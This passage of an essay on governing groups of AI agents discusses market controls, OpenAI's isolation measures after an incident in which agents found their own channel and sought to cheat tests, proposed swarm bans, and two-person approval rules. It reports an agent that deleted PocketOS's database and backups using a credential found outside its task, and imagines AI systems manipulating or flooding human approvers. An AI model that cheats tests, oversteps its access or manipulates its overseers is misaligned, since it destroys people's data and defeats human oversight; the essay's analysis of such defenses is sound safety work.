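Privacy is a harder problem. To trace a failure, investigators need to know what each agent read, decided and did. But a hospital's agents handle patients' records, and a personal assistant has data on where its user goes and what they buy. Because each agent's identity can be traced to its owner, anyone with full access could reconstruct a large part of a person's life. The market could limit access to a few vetted investigators and delete old records, though deleting them would make slow harm even harder to trace.

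Whoever runs the market would also have enormous power, because they could freeze a company's funds, destroy its agents' reputations or pause its trade. Tomašev and colleagues would keep some of the circuit breakers' triggers secret, as auditors do with some of their checks, so a company might not be able to tell whether a pause was justified. If the operator also sold its own agents, competitors would have reason to worry. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that powerful people, or a patchwork AGI, could capture the controls and use them against others. They call for accountable and incorruptible governors but don't explain how to find them.

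They also argue that a group of agents may be easier to govern than a single AGI, because people can regulate what passes between agents more easily than what happens inside a model. This is plausible for agents that can communicate only through the market, but less so for agents like those in the Hugging Face attack, which found their own channel.

### Isolation at OpenAI and a ban on swarms

OpenAI controlled both the agents and the network they ran on, an advantage that a market operator would lack. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* reports that the company paused some work in which AI could run code or use the internet. It then isolated its networks more strictly, began continuous security testing and temporarily slowed testing. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) adds that OpenAI was rewriting its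 Preparedness Framework, its main document on how it handles dangerous capabilities.

Most of these changes concern links, and they were overdue. But in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, METR's Ajeya Cotra calls concentrating only on secure test environments a "losing battle". Cotra argues that agents will be much more capable in six months and, if they are just as determined to pass, will look for new weaknesses. Cotra wants every company held to minimum standards for training models so that the models are no longer motivated to cheat. For a developer's own agents, then, better isolation mostly gives the developer time to fix the models.

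Davenport (2026), in *It's the Agents, Stupid!*, wants to outlaw large swarms of agents. He argues that people have to stay involved and can keep track of perhaps fewer than ten agents. That limit is plausible. At ten seconds each, a person would need 194 hours, or nearly five working weeks, to go through the 70,000 messages and files from the Hugging Face incident, and ten seconds isn't long enough to understand a technical message.

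A ban would be simple, and it wouldn't give a market operator access to anyone's records. But it would prevent a great deal of useful work. It would rule out the 1,000 agents that reproduced the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem and the 10,000 or so that, as Davenport himself mentions, OpenAI used to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the motion of fluids. With a limit of ten, even the 16 agents that wrote a compiler would be illegal. The loss will probably grow as agents need less help to work in groups. In *The Dot and the Swarm*, Mollick (2026) says he had expected people to have to design such groups carefully, like companies, but now thinks agents can learn to organize the work themselves.

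The number of agents is also a poor guide to the danger. OpenAI didn't set out to create a swarm in July, so a law against swarms would have had to treat its separate tests as a group before they became one. If every shop in a town has its own pricing program, there is no swarm in Davenport's sense, but the shops can still overcharge everyone. A narrower rule might limit how many agents can run together when they have access to the internet or to other people's systems, which would leave most mathematical work unrestricted.

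Davenport doubts that agents can be trusted to monitor each other. Some researchers at Google DeepMind hope they can, but he notes that those researchers think nobody has yet worked out how. If he is right, large groups of agents need limits on what they can do, because nobody will be able to follow all their communication.

### Where output becomes action

On April 24, 2026, a single AI agent deleted the main database of PocketOS, a company that serves car rental businesses, along with the backups. According to *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business* (Aquino, 2026), the agent was doing a routine task in a test copy of the company's systems when a login problem stopped it. It decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume, searched for a credential that would let it do so, and found one in a file unrelated to the task. Thirty hours later, the founder was still working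 to restore service.

No swarm was involved, so a map of links between agents would not have helped. Better training might have, but a storage company can limit this kind of damage without knowing anything about the agent. For example, it can delay deletions by a day or keep backups that the same credential can't access.

Controls at the point of action have the great advantage of working without identifying who or what is acting. A bank that holds large payments to new recipients for an hour delays a confused agent, a cascade of faulty invoices, a thief and an AGI alike. Many companies that make DNA to order already check their customers and the sequences they request. These checks also help against a disconnected AI system that gets a person to place the order.

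The controls get expensive if they cover every action. If a company's agents make 10,000 payments a day and a person needs two minutes to check each one, checking them all would take 333 hours, or about 42 full-time employees. Checking only the largest 1 percent would take one employee less than half a day. To save this time, the company has to decide in advance which actions are large or hard to reverse, and if it decides wrongly, the employee will check the wrong payments.

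These controls also miss harm that builds up through small steps. No sensible control would stop a petrol station from raising its price by a cent, for example. The controls also do little against a harmful plan that every official has approved, because the payments for it are properly authorised.

The case for such controls is strongest in critical infrastructure. *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026) points out that an AI failure at a bank might cause an unnecessary fraud alert, while one at a utility could cut off power or water. It compares the present with the 1990s, when utilities gradually connected their systems to the internet, which has left them struggling with cyber threats ever since. Operators are well placed to set limits, such as how much a program may change the flow through a line or a pump without a person's consent. Many already have a regulator that could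 require such limits.

### When the approver is the channel

Most of these controls rely on a person to approve or reject an action. That works well when an agent is about to delete a database, because the person can judge the situation independently and has no reason to want the database gone. It works badly if the danger is that an AI system acts through the people who trust it. In that case, the system has influenced the approver's judgment, so the approval is no longer an independent check.

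The energy ministry that asked a disconnected superintelligence where to build power stations would have this problem, because the official who asked for the plan would find it convincing and approve it. That would satisfy a rule that a human must approve every plan, but the rule wouldn't have stopped anything. The experiments on advice suggest this isn't far-fetched, since people accepted most of a chatbot's wrong answers even when they were paid for correct ones.

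More approvers help only if they use different information. Suppose each approver overlooks a flawed plan half the time. If two work independently, a quarter of flawed plans get through, and with three, one in eight does. But if all three read the same AI-written summary and it leaves out the flaw, the plan gets through. The ministry should therefore have someone work from the original data and form an opinion before seeing the recommendation. Using a second AI system instead would be cheaper, but different models often make the same mistakes.

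The EU's AI Act has a rule of this kind for one narrow purpose, identifying people remotely from their faces or other physical features. The user of such a system generally may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. The independence of these checks matters more than their number.

Tomašev and colleagues also warn that a very capable group of agents might manipulate the people who approve its actions, or send them more requests than they can consider. An approver who gets 400 requests a day will soon approve most of them at a glance. An organization can reduce the number of requests by requiring human approval only for important decisions, and can protect its staff from manipulation by making it easy to refuse without giving a reason.

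Limits on what any one person can do on an AI system's word may be more reliable than better judgment. In the invented case of a model that talks to 3,000 people, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance of agreeing to do something seriously harmful, at least one would very probably agree. Now suppose that the harmful act requires two particular people in the same office, so that the 3,000 people form 1,500 pairs. The chance that both members of a pair agree is one in a million, and the chance that this happens in at least one pair is

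1 − (1 − 0.000001)¹⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.15%

The real figure would be higher, because one colleague who was convinced might convince the other. But it would have to be hundreds of times higher before the second person became useless. Banks and armies have long used two-person rules to guard against people who have been bribed or threatened, and any organization can adopt them without waiting for a law.

They are least useful against deception, since two honest officials can miss the same flaw. When a plan might hide a flaw, the ministry can start with one power station, choose designs it can later change, and keep enough experts of its own to do without the system's advice. The ministry would then lose some, perhaps much, of the benefit of having a superintelligence.

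### Preparing for failures that get through

Each of these measures will sometimes fail, which is the main argument for resilience, a society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call resilience the most neglected defense against AI risks and want it to become central. They favor a broad set of defenses, of which alignment (making models behave as people intend) is only one.

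Kapoor and colleagues expect very capable models to remain widely available. If they do, careful leading developers won't be enough to keep a society safe. Amodei also says that one careless company is enough to endanger the public, but he concludes that the law should bind every company. The two positions differ more in emphasis than in substance. Kapoor and colleagues accept that slowing AI progress can provide valuable time, but they criticize people who treat it as the main way to stay safe.

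Resilience is especially attractive for networks because it doesn't require anyone to predict which link will fail. It could also help a lot against a hostile AGI. In the simple model, raising the chance that a day's repair work succeeds from 40 to 80 percent shortened the blackout caused by the AGI from more than two years to 16 days. But recovery needs survivors who are free to act, so resilience is no substitute for preventing the worst outcomes.

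Resilience may not stay neglected. Woollaston (2026), in *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?*, reports that the OpenAI Foundation has committed $25 billion to "societal resilience in the age of AI". The term is broad enough to cover both vaccines and retraining office workers, so the effect of the money will depend largely on what the foundation funds.

Pendleton and colleagues think infrastructure can be improved cheaply only for a short time. They expect AI to replace more of the workers who could step in when it fails. AI also depends on the power, water and communications that it increasingly helps to manage. A water company that still employs people who can run the pumps by hand can keep them by continuing to pay their salaries. If it lets them go and later removes the manual controls, it will have to buy new equipment and train new people before it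 can safely switch the AI off.
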